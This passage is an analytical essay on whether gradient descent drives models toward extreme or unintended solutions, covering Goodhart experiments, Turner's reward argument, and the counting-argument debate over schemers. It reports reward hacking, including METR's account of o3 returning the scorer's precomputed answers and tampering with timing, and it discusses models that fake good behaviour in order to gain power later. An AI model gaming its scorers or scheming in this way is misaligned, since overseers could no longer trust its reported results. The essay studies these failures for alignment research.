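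A manager judged by the number of nails produced doesn't have to be a powerful optimizer to end up with useless ones. Shaving a little off each nail and checking the count will get there. Evidence that SGD is strong or weak therefore doesn't tell us whether an objective leads to an extreme solution.

A limit on the score doesn't remove the danger either. Scores on software tests can't exceed 100%, but a program that contains the expected answers may score 100% where a real attempt at the task scores 90%. The danger comes from unusual solutions that score higher than ordinary ones. Networks that fit all the random labels have the same training error, so that error doesn't steer SGD toward a strange one.

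### Wrong labels and right ones

Networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, and they usually gave mislabelled images their true class before memorizing the wrong label. But without strong regularization, they eventually fitted nearly all the wrong labels too, so one might still find their ability to fit noise worrying.

Random mistakes are also harder to learn than consistent ones. If raters consistently approve of confident answers, correct or not, the examples containing this mistake share a pattern that the network can learn like any other. Experiments with random labels may therefore understate how quickly a network would adopt a systematic error. The reply is right on this point, which makes the second premise more serious, because training has no general way to correct its own objective.

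But copying a mistake is different from taking it to an extreme. Suppose raters wrongly approve 5% of the answers they see. A network that learns to predict their approval will reproduce those errors. If developers then train a second network to produce the answers with the highest predicted approval, it may find answers unlike any the raters saw, for which the predictions could be badly wrong. Fitting random labels resembles the first stage and provides no evidence about the second, where extreme solutions become a concern.

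### Whether gradient descent makes Goodhart's law worse

AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant posed the title question of *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*. He suspected that human approval is a good guide for choosing among randomly drawn plans but a bad one for choosing among plans that a local search has optimized for approval. In his example, an AI system could design rockets to written specifications until a person approved one, or it could also optimize each design for approval by an accurate model of that person. He thought the second procedure was probably more dangerous because human approval would no longer be an independent test.

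To find out, he proposed comparing points with the same score on a substitute objective, some found by random sampling and others by local search. If the points from local search do worse on the true objective, then local search is more prone to Goodhart's law than random sampling, for reasons other than reaching higher scores.

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran a version of this experiment. The true objective was a small network with three hidden layers of ten units. The substitute was a second network of the same design, trained to imitate the first from 50 sample points. They drew a million random points and moved each by 50 gradient steps on the substitute objective. Averaged over ten repetitions, the points reached by gradient steps were fairly consistently worse on the true objective than random points with the same substitute score.

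The effect reversed when they trained the substitute to match the slope of the true objective instead of its values, and gradient steps then found better points than random drawing did. So even in this tiny model, the harm depended on the kind of error in the substitute as well as on the search.

In this experiment, Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen trained the network for the true objective on random data because untrained networks were so smooth that the substitute could copy them too easily. Neither they nor Garrabrant used the fit as evidence of SGD's strength. A commenter in the discussion came closest, inferring from the success of image classifiers that gradient descent can supply "somewhere between thousands and trillions of bits of optimization". Such figures measure how much better a result is than random guessing, so a clerk's table of labels would score just as highly.

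John Maxwell, another contributor, argued that optimizing hard for a substitute can be harmless. If the substitute equals the true value plus unrelated error of roughly constant size, the designs that score highest on it will also tend to have a high true value. For example, if the true value and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, designs that score 6 average a true value of 3, and designs that score 8 average 4.

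The result changes if the errors are rare but large. Suppose the substitute is exactly right for almost every design but adds 100 points to one in a million. The top-scoring of 1,000 random designs will almost always be one that the substitute scores correctly, with a true value of about 3.2. Among ten million designs, about ten will have the extra 100 points, and the search will pick the best of those ten, whose true value averages about 1.5. The larger search therefore finds a worse design. So the third premise can be true of one substitute and false of another, even if both are accurate on nearly every design.

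A local search may also miss such errors. One reply to Garrabrant compares it to water flowing downhill in the United States, which is far more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. A working rocket design probably has many slightly worse neighbours from which a search can reach it. A design that manipulates the experimenter, perhaps by spelling out a message, may stop working after any small change, in which case a search by small steps would seldom find it. This argument rests on intuition, and Garrabrant had the opposite intuition. He cited adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a network misjudges them.

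### High reward and the pursuit of reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner questions a different step, the common assumption that a network trained to earn reward will come to pursue reward. He defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that training will probably not produce such systems by default.

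Turner reasons that reward makes some computations more likely to happen again during training. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. A robot that pursues clean floors may get as much reward in training as one that pursues reward itself, so selecting for reward alone doesn't favour the robot that pursues reward. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

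Turner doesn't mention random labels, and his argument is compatible with SGD being a strong optimizer. He distinguishes the score that training reaches from the goal that the trained network pursues. A network could earn an extremely high reward through an unintended solution without ever representing reward. High reward therefore doesn't imply that the system would seize control of the reward itself, but this doesn't refute the conclusion about extreme solutions.

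A commenter on the essay objected that, because real reward signals are imperfect, a system that understands the world well can get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by doing the task. The commenter saw the resulting lower loss as a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find such a system. The commenter agreed that gradient descent won't find the best policy, but asked which specific failures would keep it from finding this one. Turner answered that the network's own choices determine what it learns from, so it may never try the actions that would teach it to pursue reward.

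The scope of the claim is also disputed. A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that directly reinforce successful actions without planning through a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

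### Counting the possible solutions

Another argument for expecting unintended solutions doesn't depend on extreme scores. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to training, the argument is that many goals would lead to good behaviour during training but few of them are intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one.

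Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target is Joe Carlsmith's argument that training might produce schemers, systems that behave well in order to gain power later. They reply with a parallel argument about overfitting. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. If a network trains on 992 of these additions, the number of functions that fit them all is

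19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

and almost every one of them gives wrong answers to most of the other additions. Counting functions therefore predicts that a trained network will fail on new sums, yet networks do learn to add.

Belrose and Pope also point out that the bad solutions exist and that training can reach them. Researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data, and the weights of these networks were close to those SGD normally finds. On a two-class task, one set of these networks scored below 53% on new examples, while networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5%.

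Belrose and Pope don't mention random labels either, but the random-label experiments show when their objection applies. Networks that memorized the same random labels disagreed widely about new images, whereas networks trained on true labels largely agreed. Counting solutions is a better guide when the data contain no pattern that favours one over another.

In his reply to the essay, Hubinger accepted that networks generalize but denied that this discredits counting arguments. He said Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A simple function usually corresponds to many more settings of a network's weights than a complicated one, because it leaves many weights free to vary. Counting weight settings, or programs, therefore predicts that networks will generalize. He thought the same kind of count could still favour deceptive systems.

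Hubinger conceded that he had no airtight proof and said he had become more optimistic about settling the question by experiment. Belrose answered that Hubinger's examples came from theories about programs of varying length, whereas training adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size. They disagree about which solutions SGD favours among those that fit. Experiments with random labels can't settle this, because random labels remove the patterns that would normally influence which solution SGD finds.

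A commenter on the essay cites a more direct experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned a simple but unintended rule, which was to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this.

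### Weak optimization as a safeguard

If strong optimization is dangerous, failures to reach the optimum could be useful. Suppose raters judge 2% of answers wrongly. A network that always answers honestly agrees with them 98% of the time, while one that models the raters, including their mistakes, can reach 100%. Training that stops at a simple, honest rule would miss the last 2% but produce the better system. Some alignment researchers have discussed relying on such shortfalls but worry that improvements to SGD would eliminate them.

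In a small example with label noise, stopping training early gave Baygorrea and Gomes's networks a worse fit to the objective, but they classified new digits far better than after they had memorized the wrong labels.

Those errors were random, though, which is why the networks learned them late. A network might learn a consistent bias among raters as early as it learns the intended behaviour, and stopping early would then preserve the bias. Weak optimization can also keep a network from learning honest behaviour, not only manipulation, so a developer who relies on it needs some reason to think that the harmful solution is harder to find than the honest one.

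### Models that exploit their scorers

More direct evidence comes from tests in which a trained model can raise its score without doing the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set. METR attributed most of the difference to the model being able to read the full scoring code in the research tasks. In one of them, which asked for a faster program, o3 wrote code that found and returned the answer the scorer had already computed, and interfered with the timing. This is much better evidence than fitting noise about whether training finds extreme solutions, because the task had an ordinary solution that served its purpose and an unintended one that scored higher. It also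 tests the claim about any objective on something other than a fixed list of answers, although 30% is well short of always finding the highest score. METR observed the model after training, so its results don't establish that SGD produced this behaviour because similar exploits had earned more reward. Testing that would require training records, or a new training run in which experimenters plant an exploit and track how often the model uses it.
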